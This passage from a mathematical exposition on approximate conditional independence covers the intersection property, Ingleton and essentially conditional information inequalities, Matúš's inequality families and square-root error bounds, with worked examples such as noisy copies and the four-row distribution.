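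Peters also gives the following counterexample, relabelled here to match this section. C is uniform on two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. B is C plus noise of at most 0.3, so B and C always have the same sign. A is a noisy signal whose distribution depends only on the sign of B. Both premises hold, but A depends on B and C. This distribution fits two causal graphs, C → B → A and B ← C → A, and Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct one from observations alone.

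### Nearly identical bits

Kenig proved in 2025 that the intersection property has no finite error factor even among strictly positive distributions. For every λ there is a strictly positive distribution with

I(A;BC) > λ · [I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B)].

Kenig's construction gives each of A, B and C four bits:

- **One private fair bit**, independent of everything else.
- **Two weakly linked bits**, one shared with each of the other two variables. Both bits of a linked pair are 0 with probability 1 − 3x, and each of the other three combinations has probability x.
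- **One bit from a linked triple.** The three bits of the triple are all 0 or all 1 with probability ½ − 3y each, and each of the six mixed combinations has probability y.

Every combination has positive probability as long as x and y are positive. As x and y approach 0, the linked pairs become constant and the triple becomes three copies of one fair bit. The premise errors then go to 0, while I(A;B), and therefore I(A;BC), stays near 1 bit.

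The triple is enough on its own. With y = 0.001, each premise has an error of 0.013 bits and I(A;BC) is 0.975 bits.

An even simpler example uses noisy copies. Let A be a fair bit, and let B and C be copies of A, each flipped independently with probability δ. B and C differ with probability 2δ(1 − δ). Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. Then H(B|C) = h(2δ(1 − δ)), while H(B|AC) = h(δ), because C says nothing more about B once A is known. Each premise therefore has the error

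I(A;B|C) = I(A;C|B) = h(2δ(1 − δ)) − h(δ).

| δ | Error of each premise | I(A;BC) | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.742 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.979 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.998 | 53 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000019 | 0.999998 | 25,800 |

B alone already carries 0.919 bits about A when δ = 0.01, and 0.989 bits when δ = 0.001.

All these distributions are strictly positive, but as δ goes to zero they converge to three exact copies, where the property fails. Entropies change continuously with the probabilities, so the premise errors converge to 0 while the conclusion's error converges to 1, which rules out even a square-root bound. This is the missing edge in the third of Kaced and Romashchenko's figures, because strictly positive distributions come arbitrarily close to counterexamples that are not strictly positive.

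Taking independent copies multiplies all the errors, and a smaller δ can offset the growth in the premise errors. So without a limit on the size of the variables, the premise errors alone give no finite bound on the conclusion's error.

Data can't establish whether the copies are exact, either. With δ = 0.001, a sample of 100 observations has an 82% chance of containing no flipped bits. The three columns are then identical, and no test could reject either premise. Adding a small count to every cell of the table, a common way to avoid zero probabilities, makes the estimated distribution strictly positive but doesn't solve the problem.

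### Rare links and long chains

The exact proof chains the equation P(a|b) = P(a|c) along the edges of the graph. In the noisy-copies example, the edges that connect the zeros to the ones are the pairs in which B and C differ, which occur only 2% of the time when δ = 0.01. The premise error is an average over all pairs, so even a large failure of the equation on these rare pairs can add little to the error.

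The graph can also be connected by common pairs, but only through long paths. Let B be a whole number from 0 to 100, chosen uniformly, and let C be B or B + 1 with equal probability. The probability that A = 1 rises steadily from 25% at B = 0 to 75% at B = 100. The graph is a single long path, so the exact property holds for these B and C. A depends only on B, so A ⊥ C | B holds exactly. Knowing C narrows B down to two neighbouring numbers, for which the probabilities that A = 1 differ by half a percentage point, so the error of A ⊥ B | C is only about 0.00002 bits. Yet I(A;BC) is 0.063 bits, about 3,000 times as much, because the small changes in the distribution of A accumulate over a hundred steps along the path.

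An identity shows what the premise errors leave out:

I(A;BC) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) + I(B;C) − I(B;C|A).

The conclusion's error is therefore at most the sum of the premise errors plus I(B;C). For noisy copies with δ = 0.01, I(B;C) is 0.860 bits and I(B;C|A) is 0, so the bound holds with equality. If B and C are at least as dependent given A as they are without it, the last two terms of the identity add up to zero or less, so the factor on the premise errors is at most 1. The simplest case is when B and C are independent. Boege states the exact version of this criterion.

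The extra term also appears for individual strings, where the length of the shortest program that prints a string replaces entropy. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, studies functions of two strings that depend only weakly on each string separately. Such a function depends weakly on both together, up to the mutual information between the strings. Without that term, the best bound grows faster than any computable function.

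### What a lower bound on the probabilities buys

A fixed positive lower bound on the probabilities keeps the distribution away from the counterexamples and restores a finite factor. An explicit factor follows from a theorem in Marton's *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in discrete product spaces* (2015). The theorem bounds the divergence between two joint distributions by a constant times the average divergences between their conditional distributions of one variable given the others.

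To apply the theorem here, we fix a value a and compare the distribution of (B, C) given A = a with the overall distribution of (B, C).

1. The average of this divergence over all values a is I(A;BC).
2. If we hold C fixed and let only B vary, the average divergence is I(A;B|C).
3. Holding B fixed and letting only C vary gives I(A;C|B).

Let α be the smallest probability of any value of B given a value of C, or of any value of C given a value of B. Let m be the largest amount by which changing the value of one of these variables can change the probability of an event about the other. If m is below 1, then

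I(A;BC) ≤ 2/(α(1 − m)²) · [I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B)].

If B and C each have at least two values, m is at most 1 − 2α, and the factor is at most

1/(2α³).

The factor 1/(1 − m) comes from repeatedly redrawing B or C from its overall conditional distribution given the other. This process starts from the distribution of (B, C) given A = a and converges to the overall distribution of (B, C). The premise errors limit how far the first redraw moves the distribution, and the later moves shrink geometrically. Götze, Sambale and Sinulis (2018) also prove the inequality in *Higher order concentration for functions of weakly dependent random variables* and use it to study models of magnets.

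If α is 0.2, the factor is at most 62.5, so when the two premises have errors of 0.001 bits each, I(A;BC) is at most 0.125 bits. If α is 0.01, the bound on the factor is 500,000, which is rarely useful. The noisy copies with δ = 0.01 have α = 0.0198, for which the formula gives a bound of about 64,000, but that distribution needs a factor of only 8.2.

The minimum applies only to B and C. A can have any number of values, and some of its probabilities can be zero. If every combination of B and C has a joint probability of at least α, their conditional probabilities are at least α too, so the same bound holds. But the minimum must also cover combinations that never occur. In the example with the long path, every pair that occurs has a conditional probability of at least ½, but m is 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

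### The double Markov property

Even without any assumption about positive probabilities, the two exact premises have a useful consequence. If A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ C | B, there is a variable W that B determines, that C also determines, and that satisfies

A ⊥ BC | W.

This is the double Markov property, so A can depend on the pair BC only through something that B and C each determine with certainty. The two premises are also the redundancy condition for natural latents, hidden variables that summarize what several observations have in common.

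*Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) suggests proving the property by letting W be the conditional distribution of A given the observed value of B. Two values of B that lead to the same distribution of A then give the same W.

1. B determines W by definition.
2. For every pair (b, c) that can occur, the premises give P(a|b) = P(a|b,c) = P(a|c). One can therefore also compute W from C.
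3. For such a pair, P(a|b,c) is exactly the distribution recorded in W. Once W is known, the particular values of B and C make no further difference to A.

When both premises also condition on a variable D, Hayashi and Zhao conclude that A ⊥ BC | DW, where W is a label that BD and CD each determine. The direct quantum analogue fails. They give a four-qubit state in which I(A;BC|DW) is 1 bit for every label W that one can record without changing the original state.

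### Common information and how noise removes it

W is closely related to the common information that Gács and Körner introduced in 1973. Let K be the graph's connected component that contains the pair (B, C). B and C each determine K, and any other variable that each of them determines is a function of K. The common information is the entropy H(K).

W can carry less information than K. If B and C are the same random number from 1 to 4, K is that number and has 2 bits. If A depends only on whether the number exceeds 2, W has just 1 bit. For exact premises this gives

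I(A;BC) = I(A;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ H(K).

When the graph is connected, H(K) is zero, and the intersection property follows.

The bound I(A;BC) ≤ H(K) can fail when the premises hold only approximately, because a small amount of noise can reduce H(K) to zero. When B and C are exact copies of a fair bit, H(K) is 1 bit. If each copy is flipped with even a tiny probability δ > 0, all four pairs of values can occur, so the graph becomes connected and K is constant. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the same jump from 1 to 0 and notes that the two variables still have a lot in common when the noise is small. With δ = 0.01, the mutual information between B and C is 0.860 bits and I(A;BC) is 0.979 bits, but the common information H(K) is 0.

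Collecting more data does not restore the common information. Gács and Körner considered a long sequence of independent draws of the pair (B, C), where one person sees only the B values and another sees only the C values. Each person computes a string from what they see, and the two strings must agree with a probability that approaches 1. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) restates the result that the two people can agree on zero random bits per draw unless the table of joint probabilities splits into blocks. The table for noisy copies does not split into blocks, however small the noise.

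*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) shows that another measure, due to Aaron Wyner, is continuous. Wyner's measure is the amount of shared randomness two people need to generate B and C separately. For the noisy copies, A can be that shared source, because B and C are independent given A. But neither B nor C determines A, so A can't serve as W.

### Undirected graphs

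The intersection property is essential for Markov networks, which describe dependence with an undirected graph. Each variable is a node, and a missing edge between two variables means that they are independent given all the others. A set of nodes C separates A from B if every path between them passes through C. For strictly positive distributions, the independences from the missing edges imply A ⊥ B | C whenever C separates A from B, but the derivation uses the intersection property.

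Kenig illustrates the problem using four variables. The missing edges give A ⊥ C | BD and A ⊥ D | BC. In the graph, B separates A from C and D, which represents A ⊥ CD | B. If B is constant and C and D are noisy copies of A with δ = 0.01, the two pairwise statements each have an error of 0.06 bits, but the separator statement has an error of 0.979 bits. Kenig concludes that approximate pairwise independencies guarantee nothing about separators in general.

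Suppose a program builds such a graph by testing the three pairs among A, C and D, with B constant, and removing every edge whose error is below 0.07 bits. The errors for A and C given D, and for A and D given C, are both below this threshold. C and D are exactly independent given A. The program therefore removes all three edges, and the resulting graph implies that three almost identical bits are independent.

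Choosing variables for a prediction runs into the same difficulty. A Markov boundary of A is a smallest set of variables that makes A independent of all the rest. Boege notes that the intersection property guarantees only one such set. With two exact copies of A, either copy is a boundary by itself. If the copies are noisy, the only exact boundary contains both, although leaving one out loses just 0.06 bits of information about A when δ = 0.01.

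A better approach is to test joint statements instead of single pairs. Separator statements that mention every variable are saturated, so the bounds for saturated premises apply to anything the semi-graphoid axioms derive from them. If every cycle of four or more nodes in the graph has a shortcut edge, one can also direct the edges so that the resulting Bayes net has the same separations. The net's recursive basis then bounds the error of every separator statement with a factor of 1. In Kenig's example, taking the variables in the order B, C, D, A leaves one premise to test, A ⊥ CD | B, which is the separator statement itself.

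## Implications that hold exactly but have no finite error factor

The intersection property is false for some distributions, and its error bound breaks down close to them. Other implications hold for every distribution, without any condition on the probabilities, and still have no finite error factor. The standard example has four premises:

- C ⊥ D | A
- C ⊥ D | B
- A ⊥ B
- B ⊥ C | D

Together they imply C ⊥ D. Kenig and Suciu used this implication to show that some exact implications have no approximate version, however large the error factor.

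### A distribution with four possible outcomes

The counterexample to a finite factor comes from Kaced and Romashchenko. It has four binary variables and only four rows of positive probability:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Three of the premises hold exactly for any ε between 0 and ½:

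- If A is 0, then C is always 0, and if A is 1, then D is always 0. Given A, one of the two is constant, so I(C;D|A) = 0.
- If B is 0, then D is always 0, and if B is 1, then C is always 0. So I(C;D|B) = 0.
- B is a fair bit whether A is 0 or 1, so I(A;B) = 0.

The conclusion fails because C = 1 occurs only in the third row, where D is 0. D is almost a fair bit, so seeing C = 1 gives nearly 1 bit of information about it. C = 1 has probability ε, so I(C;D) is about ε bits.

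The premise B ⊥ C | D fails because of the same row. When D is 0, seeing C = 1 reveals that B is 0 too. But when D is 0, B is already 0 with a probability of about 1 − 2ε, so this news is worth only about 2.9ε bits. It also arrives with probability ε, so the error is about 2.9ε². With h(p) again standing for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p, the exact values are

I(C;D) = h(½ + ε) − (1 − ε) · h((½ − ε)/(1 − ε)),

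I(B;C|D) = 1 − h(½ + ε).

| ε | I(B;C\|D), the only premise error | I(C;D) | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0290 | 0.0790 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.000289 | 0.00978 | 33.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000289 | 0.000998 | 346 |

For small ε the factor needed is about 0.35/ε, so it exceeds any fixed λ once ε is small enough.

At ε = 0, A and C are constant and B and D are the same fair bit, so C ⊥ D holds. In this example, the conclusion's error goes to zero with the premise error, but only about as fast as the square root of the premise error. The noisy copies instead converged to a distribution that violates the intersection property.

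### From conditional inequalities to missing factors

Examples like this grew out of work on a four-variable inequality that Aubrey Ingleton published in 1971:

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B).

Ingleton was studying linear algebra, where the inequality holds with the dimensions of subspaces in place of entropies. Many probability distributions also satisfy it, but the four-row distribution does not, because the right side is 0 and the left side is positive.

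In 1997 Zhang and Yeung proved that the Ingleton inequality holds for every distribution in which A ⊥ B and A ⊥ B | C. They also proved that this conditional inequality, meaning one that holds under such conditions, does not follow from the Shannon inequalities, which were the only entropy inequalities known at the time. In 1999 Matúš found a second pair of conditions under which the Ingleton inequality holds. In 2007 he published infinite families of unconditional inequalities, from which two more conditional inequalities follow.

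Kaced and Romashchenko showed in *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (2011) that some conditional inequalities do not come from any unconditional one in which the errors of the provisos appear on the right side with finite coefficients. They called an inequality essentially conditional if it holds when the provisos are exact, but every version that replaces the provisos with finite multiples of their errors on the right side fails for some distribution. Their 2013 journal paper proves that Zhang and Yeung's inequality, Matúš's, and a new one of their own are essentially conditional.

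Kenig and Suciu built their counterexample from this work. When C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B and A ⊥ B hold, the right side of the Ingleton inequality is zero, so the inequality reduces to C ⊥ D. The inequality holds whenever C ⊥ D | B and B ⊥ C | D both hold exactly.

### Proving the exact implication

The Shannon inequalities are not enough to prove this implication. In the four-variable polymatroid that showed the need for a factor of 2, we can relabel the variables so that A and B are the independent pair. All four premises then have zero error, but I(C;D) is 1.

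One of Matúš's families supplies the proof. For every whole number k ≥ 1 and every distribution,

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C).

(Kenig and Suciu print the coefficient of I(B;C|D) as (k−1)/2, but Matúš's original five-variable inequality gives (k+1)/2.) The first four terms on the right are multiples of the premise errors. If these are all zero, only the last term remains, so

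I(C;D) ≤ I(B;D|C)/k

for every k. Since I(B;D|C) is a fixed finite number, I(C;D) must be zero.

The last term is also the reason why no member of the family gives an error factor. I(B;D|C) is not a premise error and can be large when the premise errors are tiny. In the four-row distribution, B and D are nearly copies of each other, and for ε = 0.01 this quantity is 0.919 bits. The inequalities then give the following bounds on I(C;D), whose true value is 0.0098:

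| k | From the premise error | From the last term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.9192 | 0.9195 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0919 | 0.0935 |
| 80 | 0.0117 | 0.0115 | 0.0232 |
| 1,000 | 0.1444 | 0.0009 | 0.1453 |

Every row is a valid bound, but for a fixed k, the bound stays near 1/k as ε goes to zero, while I(C;D) vanishes. Making the last term smaller requires a larger k, which also increases the coefficients of the premise errors. Each inequality corresponds to one tangent to the curve in Kaced and Romashchenko's second figure.

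The four-row distribution rules out every error factor, so the linear program for the factor has no maximum here, no matter how many copied variables one adds.

### The step that does not survive small errors

For actual distributions there is a shorter proof. It follows an approach that Matveev and Romashchenko credit to Milan Studený.

1. By the double Markov property, B ⊥ C | D and C ⊥ D | B give a variable W that B and D each determine, with C ⊥ BD | W.
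2. B determines W, so A ⊥ B gives A ⊥ W. D also determines W, so C ⊥ D | A gives C ⊥ W | A.
3. Contraction turns these two statements into W ⊥ AC, and hence C ⊥ W.
4. Contracting C ⊥ W with C ⊥ D | W gives C ⊥ D.

Steps 2 to 4 add at most the sum of the errors they start from, so only step 1 can rule out a finite error factor. When ε is 0, B and D are identical and W can be their common value. When ε is positive, the pair (B, D) can be (0,0), (1,1) or (1,0). The pair (1,0) has the same D as (0,0) and the same B as (1,1), so a variable that B and D each determine exactly must be constant. If W is constant, C ⊥ BD | W becomes C ⊥ BD, which is false.

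Matveev and Romashchenko replace W with a variable that B and D each nearly determine. Csirmaz (2026), in *Revisiting the Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, gives explicit constants for this construction, which makes repeated copies of C. It produces a series of candidates W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, starting with a constant. Write e for the sum I(B;C|D) + I(C;D|B). Then

H(Wᵢ|B) + H(Wᵢ|D) ≤ i · e,

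so each further copy can cost another e. And for at least one of the first k candidates,

I(BD;C|Wᵢ) ≤ k · e + I(B;D)/k.

This is the same trade-off as in Matúš's inequalities. More copies can reduce the unexplained dependence between C and the pair BD, but they also multiply the premise errors.

### Inequalities that fail in the limit

Matúš's inequalities are unconditional, so they also hold for almost entropic lists, as does the implication that follows from them. Kenig and Suciu state their theorem for these lists, so their counterexample does not depend on a missing edge like the one in the third figure.

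Zhang and Yeung's conditional inequality does depend on one. *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (2012) proves that it fails for some almost entropic lists. In the form of an implication, it says that

A ⊥ B, A ⊥ B | C, C ⊥ D | A and C ⊥ D | B together imply C ⊥ D.

Kaced and Romashchenko give a geometric counterexample to a finite factor for this implication. It takes place in a plane whose coordinates are the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is an odd prime and all arithmetic is modulo q. The plane has q² points, and one generates the four variables as follows:

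1. Choose C at random from the non-vertical lines y = c₀ + c₁x.
2. Choose two points A and B on this line, independently of each other. They may coincide.
3. Choose D at random from the parabolas that meet the line at A and B and nowhere else. If A and B coincide, the line is a tangent to the parabola at that point.

One can get D by adding d(x − a)(x − b) to the formula for the line, where a and b are the x-coordinates of the two points and d is a random non-zero number.

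A ⊥ B | C holds exactly by construction. C ⊥ D | A also holds exactly. A given point A lies on q lines and q(q − 1) parabolas, and each line-parabola pair is equally likely because it determines B. The same argument gives C ⊥ D | B.

The premise A ⊥ B has a small error, I(A;B) = (log₂ q)/q. The error arises because A and B coincide with probability 1/q, whereas two independent points would do so with probability 1/q², and because A and B never have the same x-coordinate when they are distinct.

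The line C and the parabola D, however, remain dependent. About half of all lines miss a given parabola, and C can't be one of these, so knowing D gives about 1 bit of information about C. The exact value is I(C;D) = (q − 1)/q.

| q | I(A;B), the only premise error | I(C;D) | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.066 | 0.990 | 15 |
| 1,009 | 0.0099 | 0.999 | 101 |
| 10,007 | 0.0013 | 0.9999 | 753 |

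Unlike in the four-row distribution, the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit as the premise error goes to zero. The joint entropy of the four variables, about 5 · log₂ q bits, grows at the same time, so the table alone does not rule out a weaker bound for variables of limited size.

To rule out such a bound for the Zhang–Yeung inequality, Kaced and Romashchenko keep q fixed and change A. They take m independent copies of the whole configuration and replace the m values of A with a compressed record that keeps almost only the information missing from the m values of B. The Slepian–Wolf theorem, a standard result on data compression, guarantees that such a record exists. The new A is nearly independent of B, and A ⊥ B | C still holds exactly because the old A determines the new one.

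Dividing all entropies by m and letting m grow gives an almost entropic list in which both provisos have zero error. With q = 101, I(C;D) in this list is still 0.990 bits, but I(C;D|A) and I(C;D|B) add up to at most 0.066 bits, so the inequality fails by more than 0.9 bits. Actual distributions come arbitrarily close to this list. Therefore, even for variables of bounded entropy, no function of the two proviso errors that goes to zero with them can bound how far the inequality fails.

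### Where the exact proof breaks down

Kaced and Romashchenko's own conditional inequality also fails in the limit, and its proof shows why. It is again the Ingleton inequality, now under the conditions that A ⊥ B | C and that A and B together determine C.

The proof keeps C and D and redraws A and B separately, each from its conditional distribution given C and D. Call the new variables A* and B*. They are independent given CD, and each has the same joint distribution with C and D as before. Two ways of writing the entropy of all four variables then give

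H(CD) + H(A|CD) + H(B|CD) ≤ H(D) + H(A|D) + H(B|D) + H(C|A\*B\*).

If H(C|A\*B\*) is zero, this rearranges to the Ingleton inequality. To show that it is zero, suppose the values a and b occur together after the redraw. Both must then be possible for the same value c of C. Since A ⊥ B | C holds exactly, a, b and c also occurred together before the redraw. A and B determined C in the original distribution, so c is the only value of C that can occur with a and b.

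This argument depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how likely they are. In the example with q = 101, A and B fail to determine the line only when they coincide, which happens once in 101 cases, so H(C|AB) is 0.066 bits. After the redraw, A\* and B\* are each a random choice between the two points where the line meets the parabola, so they coincide about half the time and H(C|A\*B\*) rises to 3.4 bits.

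The two types of inequality also differ for individual strings, where program length replaces entropy. Independence of strings makes sense only up to a small error, typically of order log n for strings of total length n. Kaced and Romashchenko prove that if the conditions of the inequalities that follow from Matúš's families hold up to errors of this size, the Ingleton inequality fails by at most order √(n log n). Strings modelled on the four-row distribution reach this order. If Zhang and Yeung's conditions hold up to errors of the same size, the Ingleton inequality can fail by an amount proportional to n.

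### Which inequalities are essentially conditional

Boege (2022) proves in *No eleventh conditional Ingleton inequality* that exactly ten minimal sets of independence assumptions guarantee the Ingleton inequality on four variables, up to swapping A with B or C with D. Five of these sets contain a single statement: C ⊥ D, A ⊥ C, A ⊥ C | B, A ⊥ B | CD and A ⊥ C | BD. None of these five gives an essentially conditional inequality, because we can drop the assumption and the inequality still holds if we add the assumption's error once to the right side.

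The other five sets are pairs, and all give essentially conditional inequalities. The table also includes Kaced and Romashchenko's inequality, which has a functional dependency among its provisos. The last column concerns the implication from the provisos, together with C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B and A ⊥ B, to C ⊥ D.

| Provisos | Inequality holds for almost entropic lists | Implication has a finite factor |
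|---|---|---|
| A ⊥ B and A ⊥ B \| C | no | no |
| A ⊥ B \| C and B ⊥ D \| C | open | not settled |
| A ⊥ C \| D and A ⊥ D \| C | yes | yes, at most 2 |
| B ⊥ C \| D and C ⊥ D \| B | yes | no |
| A ⊥ C \| D and B ⊥ C \| D | open | not settled |
| A ⊥ B \| C and AB → C | no | no |

The third row shows that an essentially conditional inequality can still lead to an implication with a finite factor. The corresponding family of Matúš's inequalities has the leftover term I(C;D|A)/k, which is a problem for the conditional inequality because I(C;D|A) can be large there. In the implication, this term is a multiple of a premise error, so k = 1 already gives a factor of 2. The copying method also gives a factor of at most 2 for the same implication, written with different letters.

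The published counterexamples for the two unsettled cases don't decide whether a factor exists, because A and B remain dependent in them even in the limit. In Boege's counterexample for the fifth row, one row of the distribution has probability ε, and each proviso has an error of about 1.6ε bits. The Ingleton inequality fails by an amount of order ε · log(1/ε), so the coefficient needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and is about 5 at ε = 0.000001.

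All known essentially conditional inequalities have at least two provisos, and Kaced and Romashchenko asked whether one could be enough. Boege (2025) notes in *The entropy profiles of a definable set over finite fields* that very few such inequalities are known. Most of the counterexamples use binary variables, which obey extra rules that other variables do not. The line and parabola example is an exception, and Boege generalizes it to distributions defined by polynomial equations over finite fields, to provide a source of new examples.

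Boege's main motivation is a question from Gómez, Mejía and Montoya about the Ingleton inequality under four assumptions: A ⊥ C | D, A ⊥ D | C, B ⊥ C | D and B ⊥ D | C. The first two are enough to imply the inequality, but nobody knows whether it is essentially conditional when all four errors can be used to bound its failure. If it is, no finite list of polynomial inequalities can describe the almost entropic lists for four or more variables. Matveev and Romashchenko prove that when the four relative errors are at most ε, the inequality fails by at most order ε · log(1/ε), so any counterexample to a finite error factor would have to be subtle.

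In 2026 Csirmaz added a new infinite family that involves two further variables, E and F, which can be anything. Let S be the amount by which the right side of the Ingleton inequality exceeds the left, and let S′ be the same difference with E and F in place of A and B. Then for every k ≥ 1,

S + S′ + (k − 1) · [I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|C)] + I(B;C|D) + I(B;D|C) + I(C;D)/k ≥ 0.

If the four provisos hold exactly, letting k grow gives S + S′ ≥ 0. So the pair E and F can violate the Ingleton inequality by at most the slack with which A and B satisfy it. Csirmaz also proposes a sharper family and has checked it numerically for k up to 9, but there is no general proof yet.

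## Weaker guarantees when no linear bound exists

Matúš's inequalities bound the error of C ⊥ D by multiples of the premise errors plus a leftover term, I(B;D|C)/k, which shrinks as the multiples grow. Kenig and Suciu proved that a bound of this shape always exists if the exact implication holds for all almost entropic lists. In that case, for every ε > 0 there is a finite λ such that, for every distribution,

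error of the conclusion ≤ λ · (sum of the premise errors) + ε · (total entropy),

where the total entropy is the joint entropy of all the variables. In Matúš's case, ε = 1/k and λ = (k+3)/2 will do, because I(B;D|C) never exceeds the total entropy. An ε of 0.01 then goes with a λ of 51.5.

If the total entropy stays below a fixed limit, the theorem guarantees that the conclusion's error goes to zero as the premise errors do. One first picks ε small enough to make the last term negligible, then requires premise errors small enough to offset the resulting λ. *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* describes one of Matúš's conditional inequalities as robust in this sense. The required accuracy depends on the entropy limit and the tolerated error, but it is not proportional to the tolerated error.

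The extra term has to grow with the entropy. If it were fixed at 0.001 bits, for example, applying the bound to n independent copies of a distribution would show that n times the conclusion's error is at most nλ times the premise errors plus 0.001. Dividing by n and letting n grow would remove the extra term and leave a linear bound, which the four-row distribution rules out.

The condition about almost entropic lists is necessary too. Suciu points out that if the bound held for all distributions, it would also hold for their limits, by continuity. Setting the premise errors to zero would then give the exact implication for those limits. Zhang and Yeung's conditional inequality fails for some almost entropic lists, so it has no version with an extra term of this kind.

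### The proof through cones

A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. Almost entropic lists form a convex cone, but entropic lists don't, since halving the entropies of the parity example gives a list that no distribution has. As Csirmaz explains, joining two independent distributions adds their entropies, so sums of almost entropic lists are almost entropic. To multiply a list by a positive number c, one can take n independent copies of the distribution, keep them all with probability c/n, and otherwise replace every variable with a blank. Each group of variables then has c times its original entropy, plus an amount h(c/n) that vanishes as n grows. For the parity example with c = ½ and n = 1,000, each variable has 0.506 bits of entropy instead of 0.5.

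Kenig and Suciu's proof uses the linear inequalities that hold on this cone.

1. Each error is a linear expression in the joint entropies, so we can treat it as a list of coefficients.
2. Consider only the almost entropic lists whose premise errors are zero. Every inequality that holds on the whole cone holds for them, and so does "minus the premise error is at least 0" for each premise.
3. Adding non-negative multiples of these inequalities gives more inequalities that hold for the restricted lists. If one of the sums were "minus the conclusion's error is at least 0", moving the premise errors to the other side would give a linear bound.
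4. By a standard theorem on closed convex cones, every linear inequality that holds for the restricted lists is either such a sum or a limit of such sums. The exact implication therefore guarantees sums whose coefficients come as close as we like to those of "minus the conclusion's error is at least 0".
5. The remaining differences between the coefficients can be made to add up to at most ε. No joint entropy exceeds the total entropy, so these differences contribute at most ε times the total entropy.

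For polymatroids, finitely many inequalities generate all the others, so the set of sums in step 3 already contains its limits. The extra term then disappears, which is consistent with every implication that holds for all polymatroids having a finite factor.

Kenig and Suciu's earlier example of triples with x₁ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂² shows what happens when a limit is missing. These triples are the entries of the positive semidefinite 2×2 matrices, with x₁ and x₃ on the diagonal and x₂ in the other two places. They form a closed convex cone in which x₁ = 0 implies x₂ = 0. For every ε > 0, they also satisfy

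x₂ ≤ x₁/ε + (ε/4) · x₃,

because the right side is at least √(x₁x₃), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. If x₁ is zero, what remains is x₂ ≤ (ε/4) · x₃. As ε shrinks, these inequalities approach x₂ ≤ 0, but none of them reaches it. Reaching it would require x₂ ≤ λx₁ for some finite λ, and these triples have no such λ, so the term with x₃ can't be dropped.

We can, however, choose ε separately for each triple. With x₁ = 0.0001 and x₃ = 1, setting ε to 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0125 on x₂. The best choice, ε = 0.02, lowers the bound to 0.01, which is √(x₁x₃).

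### A square-root bound for four variables

The same choice turns Matúš's inequalities into a usable bound. Suppose each of the four premises C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B, A ⊥ B and B ⊥ C | D has an error of at most η, and I(B;D|C) is at most H. The coefficients of the premise errors add up to k + 4, so

I(C;D) ≤ (k + 4)η + H/k.

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks. They balance when k is near √(H/η), which gives about

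2√(Hη) + 4η.

k has to be a whole number, and rounding it up adds at most another η to the bound. H can't exceed the logarithm of the number of values of B or of D, so H = 1 is safe if either is binary. With H = 1 and η = 0.0001, the best k is 100, and the bound is 0.0104 + 0.01 = 0.0204 bits.

The next table compares this bound with the four-row distribution, adjusted so that its only non-zero premise error equals η.

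| η | k | Bound on I(C;D) for H = 1 | I(C;D) in the four-row distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.051 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0204 | 0.0058 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00059 |

Each time η falls by a factor of 100, the values in the last two columns fall by a factor of about 10. In the four-row distribution, I(C;D) is about 0.59√η for small η. A bound proportional to a higher power of η, such as η^0.6, would drop below this value for small enough η, so the exponent ½ is the best possible. The constant may be improvable.

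At this rate, guaranteeing a conclusion error of at most 0.01 bits requires premise errors of about 0.000025 bits each, and halving the conclusion error requires dividing the premise errors by four.

*Non-linear Information Inequalities* (2008) removes the choice of k by combining the whole series into one quadratic inequality. Write e for I(B;C|D) + I(C;D|B), and let H be the exact value of I(B;D|C). Solved for I(C;D), the inequality becomes

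I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + e/2 + √(2eH + e²/4).

Only the errors in B ⊥ C | D and C ⊥ D | B appear under the square root. Errors in the other two premises, C ⊥ D | A and A ⊥ B, count just once each. Someone with limited data should therefore use most of it for the first two. If B ⊥ C | D is the only premise that fails, with an error of 0.0001, and H is 1, the bound falls from 0.0204 to 0.0142 bits.

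No finite list of linear entropy inequalities implies this quadratic one. A finite list defines a region with flat sides, and near some points such a region always extends beyond the curved boundary of the quadratic inequality.

Kaced and Romashchenko balance the two terms in the same way for individual strings. If the conditions of Matúš's conditional inequalities hold to within an error of order √n for strings of total length n, the Ingleton inequality fails by at most order n^(3/4).

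### The theorem does not fix the rate

The square root comes from Matúš's inequalities, where λ grows in proportion to 1/ε. Kenig and Suciu's theorem guarantees a finite λ for each ε but doesn't bound how fast λ grows as ε shrinks, because the proof only shows that suitable sums exist.

The implication based on Zhang and Yeung's inequality shows how fast λ may have to grow. In the example with lines and parabolas, the premise errors add up to (log₂ q)/q and the conclusion's error is nearly 1 bit, while the total entropy is only about 5 · log₂ q bits. Any bound with an extra term would have to hold for these values at every prime q.

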